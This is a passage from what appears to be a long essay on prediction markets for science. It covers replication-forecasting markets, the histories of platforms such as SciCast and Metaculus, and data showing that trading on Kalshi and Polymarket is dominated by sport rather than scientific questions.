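| Average survey answer | 72% |
| Market's opening price, based on the original *p*-value | 76% |

The organisers had set each market's opening price from the claim's *p*-value, and by this measure the opening prices did better than the prices after about two weeks of betting. The gap between 76% and 69% is only two claims, so it may be luck. But it fits the pooled data, where the *p*-value rule did as well as the markets. The undergraduates did at least as well as people with far more training in research methods, perhaps because nobody was an expert on topics as varied as lockdown humour in Italy and the lethality of the virus among older Mexicans.

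Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, used the familiar design on classic psychology experiments that students in Hong Kong were repeating. Each trader received $50. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43, compared with 0.58 in the four pooled projects, and survey averages correlated at 0.26. The researchers call the market result "suggestive", their term for a *p*-value between 0.005 and 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the market correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.69, so these markets could have been nearly useless or better than the earlier ones. Markets and surveys each got 18 of the 28 outcomes right (64%). Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that the small gain in accuracy justifies the extra cost of a market. They also point out that participants answered the survey knowing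 they would trade later, which may have made them think harder than people who expected only a survey.

Markets failed most clearly when researchers had to forecast new experiments. Viganola and colleagues set up markets on 22 hypotheses about how groups innovate, which a DARPA programme was about to test in an online game. The final prices of the 39 traders were right on 11 of the 22, no better than coin flips. The traders put the average chance of support at 58%, but the experiments supported only 6 hypotheses. Viganola and colleagues say this was harder than forecasting replications partly because a new hypothesis has no original result, and so no *p*-value. They say the small number of traders and the unfamiliar statistical test may also have contributed.

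The final prices in those markets were also noisy. Averaging each market's price over the second half of the trading period raised the correlation with outcomes from 0.31 to 0.48. A similar average made no significant difference in the pooled replication data, but it takes little extra work, and anyone reading a small market may want to use it instead of the final price.

Most of Hanson's examples, such as continental drift and the mass of the neutrino, are more like these new hypotheses than like replications. To forecast them, markets would have to combine knowledge that nobody has yet published in a results table. Neither the one failed experiment, which had 39 traders, nor the good results on replications settles whether markets can do this.

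### Letting prices choose which studies to repeat

Since replications are expensive, a funder might use market prices to decide which ones to pay for. This creates a problem that ordinary prediction markets don't have. If traders know that only the lowest-priced studies will be replicated, they have no reason to research the others, because those contracts will never pay. They may also push a price up or down so that the funder picks a study they expect to win on.

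A decision market deals with this by giving every study some chance of selection and raising the payouts on unlikely selections, as in Liu and colleagues' scheme. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried one on 41 online experiments from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each and announced in advance that the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the other 17 would be replicated. Those 17 each had about a 12% chance of selection, so their contracts had to pay about 8.5 times as much as the others.

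Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated (83%), compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest (33%). Two studies chosen at random from the 17 in between both failed to replicate. Across the 26 replications, the Brier score was 0.188 for the market and 0.202 for a survey of the same people, a difference that chance could explain. Prices stayed informative even though they also determined which studies got a replication. But testing the two extremes makes any forecast look better than testing the middle would, and two results are too few to judge the prices of the middle studies.

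The traders were not specialists in the experiments they bet on. On average they rated their knowledge of each topic at 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and forecasts were not noticeably better for studies with higher average ratings. General training in research methods seems to have been enough for this task.

The trial also doesn't show which studies a funder should choose to replicate. Replicating those with the lowest prices would expose the most false findings, but a funder learns little from a replication that everyone already expects to fail. To learn as much as possible from each replication, a funder would choose important studies with prices near 50 cents, most of which this rule did not select.

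### Forecasts by programs

A program that could judge papers on its own would remove the need to recruit and pay traders. SCORE funded three teams to build one. One team ran markets in which only programs traded, while the other two analysed the content and arguments of papers. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that the systems learned to imitate human experts' forecasts and roughly matched their spread, but could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't.

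Later programs have done better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated SCORE's replications, opened a public contest in which teams train programs on past replications and then score claims whose outcomes they haven't seen. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that in the first round no program beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%. In the second round nearly all did, and the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The best programs now equal or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the attempt. Since a program can score thousands of papers at little cost, people who want to run a human market on replications may soon have to justify choosing it over a program as well as over a survey.

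*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid markets, in which people and programs traded together. The markets were run in April 2023 on 30 claims from six fields. The programs were simple traders, not language models. Each one represented a past replication and bought contracts when a new paper resembled the paper tested in that replication on 41 measures, such as the strength of the statistics and the standing of the journal. The researchers recruited 97 academics, paid them $40 each for taking part, and gave them $25 to trade on each claim. Each market ran for 12 hours, and a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) set the prices.

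| Average gap between price and outcome | Programs alone | People and programs | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Education | 0.46 | 0.49 | – |
| Marketing | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
| Political science | 0.48 | 0.39 | – |
| Psychology | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Sociology | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets mostly matched or beat the programs alone. That is true of the averages in four of the six fields, but each field had only five claims, and accuracy was poor. The programs alone forecast success for all 30 claims, of which 17 replicated. Brier scores calculated from the published final prices, where lower is better, are about 0.249 for the programs alone and 0.246 for the hybrid markets. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so adding people to the programs barely improved on a forecast that needs no information. On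 the 15 claims that people also priced without programs, the people scored about 0.244 and the hybrid markets about 0.258, so adding the programs may have made people's forecasts worse.

### Why researchers traded, and at what cost

Replication markets got researchers to trade on scientific questions, which Hanson's original proposal had mostly failed to do. Their organisers removed most of the obstacles that theory predicts.

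Traders bet with the sponsor's money. Someone given $50 in tokens can lose only those tokens, so even a cautious person has little reason to refuse a bet with a stranger who may know more. Traders also gave up no interest on their own savings, and the market maker was always ready to trade, so a market could work with 40 people.

The organisers also chose whom to invite. They recruited through mailing lists and social media accounts that reached thousands of researchers who cared about replication. They gave participants $50, a summary of each study, the original paper and the plan for repeating it, whereas a scientist who wants to trade on an open exchange has to find the market and read its rules.

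Markets on replication were almost certain to resolve, and to do so soon. Another team had usually already agreed to repeat the study, had published its method in advance and would report a *p*-value, so there was little to dispute. Traders in the Hong Kong markets of December 2019 and September 2020 were paid in 2020 and 2021. SCORE forecast far more claims than it could check, which made resolution less certain, and it had to add monthly prizes to keep people interested.

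A gift of $50 let people bet on science for free, but many who signed up weren't interested enough to trade. In the first round of the Hong Kong study, 136 people registered, 88 finished the survey and 64 made a trade. Viganola and colleagues wanted at least 50 traders, and more than 50 people signed up, but only 39 took part.

In most of these projects, the tokens cost between $140 and $270 per finding, excluding the organisers' time and the trading software. The replications cost much more, but somebody else had decided to pay for them. A sponsor who wanted a market on a question that nobody was planning to test would have to fund the experiment too, or leave the contracts unresolved.

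A survey of the same people takes less of their time than a market and gives nearly the same answers. Across the four pooled projects, market prices and survey averages correlated at 0.85. Researchers would need about 675 findings for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 73% and 66% accuracy, or fewer if both methods forecast the same findings. All the human replication markets described here have together resolved on little more than 200. Until there are many more replications, a sponsor has good reason to start with a survey, combine the answers with a formula that corrects for caution and optimism, and add a market only if small gains in accuracy are worth paying for.

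None of these markets could have continued without a sponsor. The organisers closed each one on a preset date, usually after about two weeks. Traders paid no fees and received money for taking part, so the markets earned no revenue and every new batch of studies needed another grant.

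## Histories of open platforms for science questions

Replication markets need traders for only a couple of weeks, but an open platform, where anyone can sign up and forecast, has to keep people interested for years, often in questions nobody has arranged to settle. Volunteers, universities and US government agencies have tried to run such platforms for science and technology since 1994. Almost none took real-money bets, so gambling laws and the cost of tying up savings explain little of what happened to them.

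### The Foresight Exchange

The first platform came directly from Hanson's proposal. In July 1994, programmers in Calgary who had read one of his papers told him they were building a play-money version for the web. The site opened that September and later became known as the Foresight Exchange. According to Midas Oracle's *HISTORY*, volunteers ran the site, players wrote the claims they bet on, and independent judges ruled on the outcomes.

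Each player received $50 of play money a week. The Los Angeles Daily News (1995) reported that the site grew from about 30 players to 1,200 in less than a year. By June 1996 it had more than 1,500 players and 200 questions, according to Hanson's *Idea Futures*. Hanson thought the odds were often too optimistic and expected a real-money market to do much better.

In *The power of play* (NEC Research Institute, 2001), David Pennock and three colleagues compared the site's past prices with outcomes. About one in five claims priced at around 20 cents came true, which is good calibration for unpaid players. But the market was only six years old, so the study could not test prices on questions that take longer to resolve, where theory predicts the largest errors.

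The institute's announcement also gave prices for three open questions. Traders put the chance that physicists would confirm the Higgs boson by 2005 at 77%, the chance of an HIV cure by 2005 at 14%, and the chance of a moon base by 2025 at 50%. None happened in time, and physicists announced the Higgs boson only in 2012. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Three questions chosen for a press release are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Hanson's complaint about optimism. A player who was certain that there would be no moon base could double their stake by betting against it, but would have to wait 24 years for the payout or find someone to buy the bet.

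The company that the developers had formed seemed defunct by 1996, but the market kept running. Twardy (2018), in *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets*, still listed it as live, calling it "very plain" and possibly the longest-running prediction market. A volunteer-run site where people trade for points costs very little to run and doesn't depend on a sponsor.

### The Policy Analysis Market

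In 2003 DARPA, the military research agency that later paid for SCORE, planned a market on events in the Middle East. Traders might have bet on how fast Egypt's economy would grow outside the oil industry, or on whether US forces would leave a particular country within two years. Critics attacked the plan as "terrorism futures", and DARPA dropped it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) explain that the programme was too small to be worth defending politically.

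Nobody had traded yet, so the episode provides no evidence about accuracy or demand, but it caused a delay. Hanson had worked on the design, which would have let people bet on combinations of events, and he did not get to demonstrate such a market to the public until 2012.

### SciCast

That demonstration took place on DAGGRE, a George Mason University market on world events that ran from October 2011 to May 2013. IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind the Good Judgment Project's tournament, funded it. Laskey and colleagues report that more than 3,000 people made at least one forecast. On an average day, only about 20 people were active, and they made about 80 forecasts in total. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) puts payments to users at $3,000 a month, or around $10 for each of about 300 monthly users. Accurate forecasters got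 nothing extra.

The same university team and sponsor opened SciCast, a market on science and technology, in November 2013. It combined Hanson's logarithmic market maker (LMSR) with his method for trading on linked questions. Hanson wrote in *Announcing*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a thousand people had registered in advance and that the team had partnered with two large associations of scientists and engineers. He hoped for thousands of expert users and thousands of questions. The team was not allowed to offer money or prizes.

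Twardy, who led SciCast, counts 10,000 participants, 1,200 variables (roughly, questions) and 130,000 probabilities over 540 days. That is about 240 probabilities a day, but only 13 per participant. In May 2014, Overcoming Bias' *SciCast Pays Out Big!* reported an average of fewer than 60 forecasts and comments a day, on a site with 473 questions. At that rate, each question received a forecast or comment about once every eight days on average. If the reported average covered the period since the launch, and both sources counted forecasts in the same way, less than a tenth of the 130,000 probabilities came in the first six months.

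Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that activity had risen to about 200 forecasts a day on some 800 questions by January 2015, which was still only about one forecast per question every four days. On a chart of SciCast's calibration, they marked an odd point that came from a single forecast. Somebody had briefly pushed an estimate to the top of its range and then moved it back. In a market with so few trades, a single trade can affect the accuracy figures.

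IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, a poster about the programme that funded SciCast, describes the crowd as more than 10,000 "scientists & engineers". But the site was open to anyone, as Defense One's *This Is How America's Spies Could Find the Next National Security Threat* (2014) reported, so the registered users were not necessarily all experts.

### What SciCast's prizes bought

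Many people in universities and government told Hanson that payments would not help, because forecasters care more about feeling involved. SciCast tested this from 26 May to 20 June 2014, after the rules had changed. Sixty randomly chosen forecasts and comments won a badge for the user's profile each Wednesday, a $25 Amazon gift card each Friday, and both each Tuesday. Since people normally made fewer than 60 contributions a day, almost every contribution would win unless activity rose. The gift cards could cost at most $12,000.

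Laskey and colleagues report that activity spiked dramatically in response to cash, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. This is good evidence that small payments can get people to contribute, but the trial paid for careless forecasts as readily as careful ones. One commenter under Hanson's announcement told someone that their edits that day were "a little too noisy to all count".

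SciCast then tried paying for accuracy. Hanson called the incentive weak because the team measured accuracy only a few weeks after each trade. If a question was still open by then, the team could compare the forecast only with the market's later estimate.

The largest trial ran from 7 November 2014 to 6 March 2015. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson announced $86,000 for the most accurate participants. But the prizes he listed, $2,250 for each of the top 15 people and $225 for each of the next 135, total $64,125. Laskey and colleagues give the same list, so the lower figure is better supported. Hanson did not explain the $21,875 difference.

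SciCast ranked participants by their realised points, from questions that had resolved, plus their expected points, which it calculated by valuing each person's open bets at the market's current probabilities. This creates a problem when few people are trading. With the LMSR's *b* at 100, someone who correctly raises a forecast from 50% to 80% can expect to gain about 19 points. But after the trade, the market's estimate is 80%, so the person gets credit for those 19 points whether or not the new estimate is justified. They lose the credit only when somebody moves the forecast back. Unless the team guarded against it, a contestant could have climbed the ranking by pushing neglected questions towards 0% or 100% just before the deadline.

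Twardy reports average errors for 619 completed questions, where 0 is the best possible score. A coin toss scores 0.5, SciCast scored 0.3, and SciCast with prizes scored 0.1. If the prizes caused the drop from 0.3 to 0.1, they cut the error by two-thirds, a much larger effect than training or teamwork had in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

But the prize questions could have scored better simply because more of them asked about unlikely events, which are easier to score well on. The 0.5 for a coin toss is consistent with two measures: the average gap between probability and outcome, and Brier's original two-sided score. On either measure, if 18% of a set of events happen, someone who forecasts 18% for every one of them scores about 0.3. If 5% happen, someone who forecasts 5% for every one scores about 0.1.

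About half of SciCast's questions were eligible for prizes at any one time, and Hanson hoped to compare their accuracy with that of the rest. He did not say in his announcement how the team chose the eligible questions. If the team favoured questions that would resolve before the contest ended in March, the eligible ones were probably easier, because forecasts improve as a question nears its end, as happened in the Good Judgment Project.

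Choosing the eligible questions at random would have solved that problem, but contestants would still have had a reason to shift attention away from questions without prizes. That would make the forecasts on those questions worse and exaggerate the benefit of paying. To measure how prizes affect a whole platform, a sponsor would need to compare separate groups of forecasters, as the Good Judgment Project did when it tested markets against polls.

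IARPA's poster reports that independent testers found SciCast up to 40% more accurate than existing benchmarks. The 40% figure is from the best comparison, not the average. The result suggests that SciCast had some skill, but it doesn't separate the effect of the prizes from that of the market.

### How SciCast ended

SciCast closed in 2015, when its main funding stopped. IARPA had scheduled the programme to run from June 2013 to June 2015, and by 2018 only a demonstration site was left. Hanson had acknowledged that SciCast cost far more than such a market needed to, because the team was developing new technology.

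IARPA was paying for the new technology. It describes the programme's goal as developing and testing methods for accurate forecasts, such as markets in linked questions and automatic ways to find questions in scientific papers and patents. An agency with that goal can stop funding a project it considers a success. To survive, SciCast would have needed someone who wanted the forecasts themselves.

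Anyone who forecasts on a question that may outlast its platform has to allow for the chance that nobody will ever score the answer. In January 2014, for example, SciCast put the chance that Amazon would use drones for commercial package delivery by the end of 2017 at slightly more than 50% (George Mason University, 2014). Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer in December 2016, as part of a small private trial in England. Judges would have had to decide whether the trial counted as commercial delivery, but SciCast had closed more than a year earlier.

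### Influenza and climate markets

Influenza suits a market better than most scientific subjects, because every winter brings new questions and health agencies soon publish the answers. From 2004, researchers at the University of Iowa ran influenza markets in which health workers traded with money from the organisers. In 2018 the British investment firm Winton sponsored a market on temperature and rainfall for university teams, who traded with free credits. Like the replication markets, these projects invited people with relevant knowledge, gave them something to trade with and settled the contracts quickly. This arrangement is harder to use for questions about the climate in 2050, because traders would have to wait decades for a result and the sponsor would have to fund the market throughout.

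Health agencies can also get forecasts without recruiting traders. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run an annual influenza forecasting contest since 2013. In the 2015–16 season, eleven teams entered fourteen models, and researchers averaged the models' forecasts into one. A market has to improve on that average to justify its cost.

The forecasting site Metaculus ran its own influenza contest with human forecasters in 2023–24. It found that giving more weight to people with good records tended to improve forecasts of when the season would peak and how severe the peak would be. But even the weighted forecast put the peak too late, and it came close to the right date only after the peak had happened. A hospital could not have used it to decide when to hire extra staff for the busiest weeks.

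### Metaculus

Metaculus is a prediction poll whose users earn points for accuracy. It opened in 2015 with a strong focus on science. Early questions included whether 2016 would be the hottest year on record and whether anyone would soon find evidence of aliens, according to Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*.

The site had little money at first. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of its founders, told the blog Slate Star Codex in 2017 that its staff had very little time and that its budget was probably a fiftieth of what the Good Judgment Project had spent. Anyone could suggest a question, but staff had to check it before it opened, because most suggestions were vague or incomplete. Rewarding forecasters with points instead of money does not remove the work of wording and judging questions carefully.

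Polls also let people earn points by copying. In a market, someone who agrees with the price has nothing to gain by trading, but in a poll they can simply enter the crowd's forecast. A user of another forecasting site told Slate Star Codex's readers that they had based their answers mostly on those of a few superforecasters. The user still ranked well above the median after seven months without logging in. When people copy, 100 forecasts may contain the research of only ten people.

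In the same discussion, a Metaculus representative said the site was considering hiding the crowd's forecast until enough people had answered. A market cannot do this, because traders need to see a price. The representative also admitted that although the site had a cooperative tone, its incentives discouraged sharing information.

Aguirre called Metaculus's accuracy "pretty good" and expected it to improve as the site grew, because more resolved questions could help the site correct for past errors and identify its best forecasters. He was less hopeful about getting people to use the results. He thought typical decision-makers want to know what *will* happen, find even an 80% forecast unsatisfying, and may distrust probabilities that are sometimes "wrong". He did not think this was wholly irrational. A manager has no way to check a single analyst's 70% forecast, whereas a platform with hundreds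 of resolved questions can show how often its 70% forecasts came true.

Some organisations have tried to use the forecasts. In 2021 Virginia's health department worked with Metaculus on contests about COVID-19. But a partnership does not show that a forecast changed a decision. To show that, an agency would have to record its plans before seeing the forecast and its actions afterwards.

Metaculus later attracted philanthropic grants and sponsors for its contests. In early 2025 it advertised a contest with the investment firm Bridgewater that offered $25,000 in prizes and possible opportunities at the firm. Bridgewater could therefore benefit by finding talented forecasters, even if it never used the contest's forecasts. Employers with that motive may keep paying for contests, but they have little reason to care whether the questions are about science.

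A smaller contest shows how prize rules affect forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) offered $10,000 for forecasts on US politics, AI, international affairs and culture. Metaculus ranked contestants by their forecasts as of 17 January, and later updates affected only the site's ordinary leaderboards. Contestants didn't have to follow the news all year to compete, but the prize gave them no reason to update their forecasts after that date. Someone who looks at a question in October is therefore relying on people who kept updating their forecasts for points.

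### From Foretell to INFER

Foretell tried to start with a specific group of users, policymakers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group that advises them, opened the poll in 2020 to forecast technology and national security. Policymakers often care about broad possibilities, such as whether the US and Chinese technology industries will separate, that are too vague to score and may take many years to become clear. Foretell therefore asked volunteers to forecast related figures that would soon be published, such as trade or investment data.

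The method gives forecasters quick feedback, but analysts still have to judge how much they can infer from each figure about the broader possibility. Even if a crowd forecast next year's trade figures perfectly, the analysts could draw the wrong conclusion from them, and scoring the crowd would not reveal that error.

The platform moved to the University of Maryland in 2022 and became INFER, then later moved to the research organisation RAND. Each new host connected it to government analysts, but a platform that depends on a host institution can lose that host whenever the institution's priorities change.

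### Sponsors, users and customers

| Platform | Who paid | Scale | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Exchange (from 1994) | Volunteers | Over 1,500 players in 1996 | Still live in 2018 |
| Policy Analysis Market (2003) | DARPA | No trading | Cancelled after political protests |
| DAGGRE (2011–13) | IARPA | About 20 forecasters a day | Replaced by SciCast |
| SciCast (2013–15) | IARPA | 10,000 participants, about 240 forecasts a day | Closed when its main funding ended |
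| Metaculus (from 2015) | Small budget, later grants and contest sponsors | $10,000 and $25,000 contests | Still running contests in 2026 |
| Foretell, later INFER (from 2020) | Research institutions | Volunteer forecasters | Moved to Maryland, then RAND |

None of these platforms closed only because it had too few active users. The Foresight Exchange kept going with a small crowd because it was cheap to run, and SciCast closed even though it was busier at the end than it had been before the prizes. But low activity makes a platform harder to defend when a sponsor reviews its budget, because the forecasts are often out of date and much of their accuracy is unproven.

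Hypermind, the play-money market, kept people trading with much less prize money than SciCast. Servan-Schreiber counts about a million trades on Hypermind over 12 years, for €72,000 in prizes, or about 7 cents a trade. SciCast offered nearly as much prize money in four months. The comparison is unfair to SciCast in one respect, because few of Hypermind's markets concerned science. People who enjoy following elections may trade on them for almost nothing, but trading on a question about graphene antennas requires a willingness to read about them.

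SciCast's other problem was finding someone to buy its forecasts, which paying more people to forecast would not have solved. Aguirre thought that most companies were too small to have their own crowd of forecasters and would ask a few people for projections instead. Larger organisations have tried internal markets. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts among them, and reports that some trials went better than others but that all were small. These organisations had employees to recruit, questions they cared about and enough money for prizes, yet their markets stayed small. This suggests that the main shortage was of managers who would act on a probability.

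## What trading data from the large exchanges show

Few of the open platforms let people bet real money, so their histories can't show whether gambling law kept cash out of science markets. Whitaker and Mazlish rejected that explanation in Works in Progress in 2024. They did not expect the field to expand dramatically even if every legal barrier disappeared, and they welcomed a test. One came soon afterwards, when the United States opened the way to contracts on elections and sport and trading on Kalshi and Polymarket grew enormously.

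### What the law allowed

Betting on elections, sport and science is legal in Britain. Yet in May 2024 the exchange Betfair had only a few dozen markets there outside sport, and it rarely offered any on economics or science. It listed politics as a sport. About £12 million was at stake on its US presidential election market, roughly as much as a single cricket match attracts.

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges like Kalshi. Federal law lets it block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. The law firm Cahill (2026) points out that the CFTC's 2011 rule implementing this power did not define the five categories, so nearly every attempt to apply it caused a dispute. None of the five covers superconductors or epidemics, and Kalshi offered weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations when it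 opened in July 2021.

The CFTC blocked Kalshi's election contracts in 2023, and Kalshi sued. In September 2024 a federal court ruled that elections were neither gaming nor illegal activity, so it did not have to decide whether the contracts were against the public interest. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, after a change of president, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

Kalshi started offering sports contracts in early 2025, and several states objected that these were unlicensed gambling. In August 2026 an appeals court agreed with Nevada (CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win*). Vladeck (2026) writes in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that three appeals courts have split two to one on the question, and he expects the Supreme Court to step in. In October, Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued Utah to protect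 the company.

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed rules that define "gaming" and set a test for when a contract "involves" a restricted activity (CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026)). It approved the final version on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The legal disputes are mainly about sport. American exchanges could list scientific contracts three years before they could list elections, so if law had been the main obstacle, science markets should have grown first.

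### Sport brought the money

In May 2024, only ten contracts on Kalshi had more than $100,000 of trading. Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026, according to Pew figures that Puresource News reprinted. Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* that Kalshi alone traded $98 billion in October 2026.

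These totals count contracts at face value, so they greatly exaggerate how much people spend on parlays. A parlay, or combo, pays out only if several events all happen, such as five teams winning. On one Saturday in September 2026, Kalshi traded contracts with a face value of $3.01 billion. Long-shot parlays made up 38% of that, or about $1.1 billion, but *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that people staked only $4.1 million on them, about a third of a cent per contract. Parlays made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion in the third quarter, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026).

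DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* (2026) also gives the amount buyers paid, which was $25.4 billion in the 30 days to 18 November, compared with $114.8 billion at face value. On Polymarket's international exchange, buyers paid $2.4 billion in the 30 days to 28 November (DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trading Volume by Week or Category* (2026)). Even by this measure, prediction markets have grown far more than Whitaker and Mazlish expected.

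Whitaker and Mazlish were wrong to think that the law blocked very few potential markets, because sport was among those it blocked. Once Kalshi could offer sport, gamblers came for the reasons they had given, because games end quickly and people already follow them. According to Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, sport and combos made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November 2026, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%.

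Professional traders followed the gamblers, as the theory predicts. Chernikova reports that institutions traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October, up from $0.6 billion in April. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told her that some of these institutions quote prices to anyone who wants to trade, some take the other side of parlays, and some exploit small traders' habits, such as overpaying for long shots. All three groups need casual bettors to trade with.

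Hedging on prediction markets remains rare. Greenlight Commodities, a Houston broker, offered prediction contracts to its power and gas clients and expected a few small trades on weekly gas-storage figures, but nobody made one. The first trade came from an environmental hedge fund that wanted to hedge its exposure to California's auction of carbon allowances. By November, Greenlight had about five active clients, whose trades were typically worth $100,000 to $250,000. The demand for hedges on carbon auctions shows that some firms want to hedge a specific event, which Whitaker and Mazlish doubted, but so few trades can't sustain a market in scientific questions.

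Savers, the third group in their theory, have stayed away too. Kalshi's open interest, the value of contracts that have not yet resolved, was $1.3 billion in November. Buyers were spending more than that every two days, so hardly anyone keeps money there for long.

### How little goes to science

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, sorted Kalshi trades up to the end of 2025 by subject. Sport accounted for 76% of the contracts traded, politics for 13%, and weather for less than 2%. Science is not among Le's six categories, or among the ten that DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume* used for Polymarket in the spring of 2026. The categories closest to science are technology and weather.

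| Polymarket subject, spring 2026 | Markets | Volume | Average per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 28,081 | $1.8 billion | $64,000 |
| Cryptocurrency | 31,630 | $799 million | $25,000 |
| Politics | 5,296 | $759 million | $143,000 |
| Economics | 581 | $92 million | $158,000 |
| Technology | 648 | $24 million | $37,000 |
| Weather | 179 | $1.4 million | $8,000 |
| Miscellaneous | 91,603 | $1.8 billion | $20,000 |

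Technology and weather together made up about half a percent of the total. Some scientific questions may be in the miscellaneous group, and many technology markets are about companies, so this share is only a rough measure of trading on science.

A substantial amount of trading is on subjects other than sport. The Cryptonomist (2026) puts trading outside sport in the first quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion on Polymarket and $5.5 billion on Kalshi. Gouker reports that the non-sport share of trading at the brokerage Robinhood rose from 15% in the second quarter to 30% in the third, as the midterm elections approached. But on Polymarket, most of the categorized trading outside sport was on politics and cryptocurrency prices.

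Defenders of the legal explanation could reply that the old rules hurt science markets indirectly, because exchanges that could not offer sports betting had few customers who might also try a question about physics. Google's internal market included entertaining questions in 2005 to interest employees. If such questions also drew people to serious ones on public exchanges, trading on serious questions should have increased as sports bettors arrived.

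### Schwarz's analysis

Dan Schwarz, who created Google's current internal market and was later chief technology officer of Metaculus, tested this in Asterisk. He collected about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to March 2026, then removed categories such as sport, cryptocurrency prices and entertainment, which left 13,500. He used his company's AI tools to search these for markets that could be useful to someone who was not betting, adjusting the criteria until the results satisfied him, and found 6,797.

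Trading on these useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election. By early 2026 it had fallen to about $466 million, although total trading had grown many times over. Over the same period, the median useful market's volume fell from $81,000 to $42,000. The arrival of sports bettors did not noticeably increase trading on other questions, at least in the first year or so.

Schwarz found the strongest trading in markets on risks such as military strikes, bank failures and measles outbreaks. He counted 2,821 of these markets, with $3.8 billion of trading. Health markets did worse when their topics were not in the headlines. Kalshi's COVID-19 contracts averaged only $8,000 each in trading. One of them, on whether Germany would pass 35,000 cases in the last week of December 2021, was priced at 3% one week before the Omicron variant hit, and it later paid out. Events priced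 at 3% should sometimes happen, so one miss proves little, but Schwarz mentions several big misses. He also found no hospital system or health agency that used the prices.

He has a business interest in the article's conclusion that people will prefer to ask a chatbot, because he runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. He left out election results because he thought few people would act on them, which lowers the total for useful markets considerably. He also removed the exchanges' weather and climate categories before looking for useful markets, so his totals probably omit most contracts on global temperature. He says that climate markets failed to attract traders, and DeFi Rate's weather figures support this. But his finding that useful trading has stopped growing applies only to the kinds of question he counted.

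### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

Schwarz compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled with the eventual outcome. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. He found no significant relationship in shorter markets. He suggests that popular short markets may attract poorly informed people, or that a few large bettors may account for much of their volume.

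Most scientific questions take longer than 90 days to resolve, and among markets that long, those with higher volume were more accurate. Adding money still might not make a price more accurate, because the heavily traded markets may cover subjects that newspapers and pollsters already follow closely, which would make them easier to forecast.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the 2024 elections. In the presidential race, both exchanges were more accurate than every model based on opinion polls. Markets on individual U.S. House districts had little trading and were less accurate as a result. The study attributes this to weak incentives, but Kalshi's district markets were also open for only six days, so traders had little time to correct mistakes.

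Le's study gives a more detailed picture of when prices are reliable. It covers 353 million trades on the two exchanges and fits the equation

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* · ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the price and *P* is how often the event happened. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices match frequencies. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the average *b* rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed to 1.32 when more than a month remained. With *a* at 0, a *b* of 1.32 means that an event priced at 70 cents happens about 75% of the time, and one priced at 10 cents about 5% of the time.

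The correction also varies by subject. Across all horizons, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics, but only 69% of the time in weather. In most subjects, prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were about as well calibrated as those in single-contract trades, and in politics on Kalshi they were worse.

These results do not measure accuracy in markets with almost no trading. Le left out markets with fewer than ten trades, and the median Kalshi market in the study had only 47. The study also has no science category, so applying its corrections to a scientific question requires assuming that traders make the same mistakes there as elsewhere.

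### Science markets that attracted traders

A few scientific questions have attracted traders without needing a sponsor. Researchers in South Korea announced the supposed superconductor LK-99 in July 2023, and by mid-August several laboratories had concluded that it was not one. Interest in the subject continued, and the following spring Kalshi's contract on room-temperature superconductors was among its most popular after those on interest rates.

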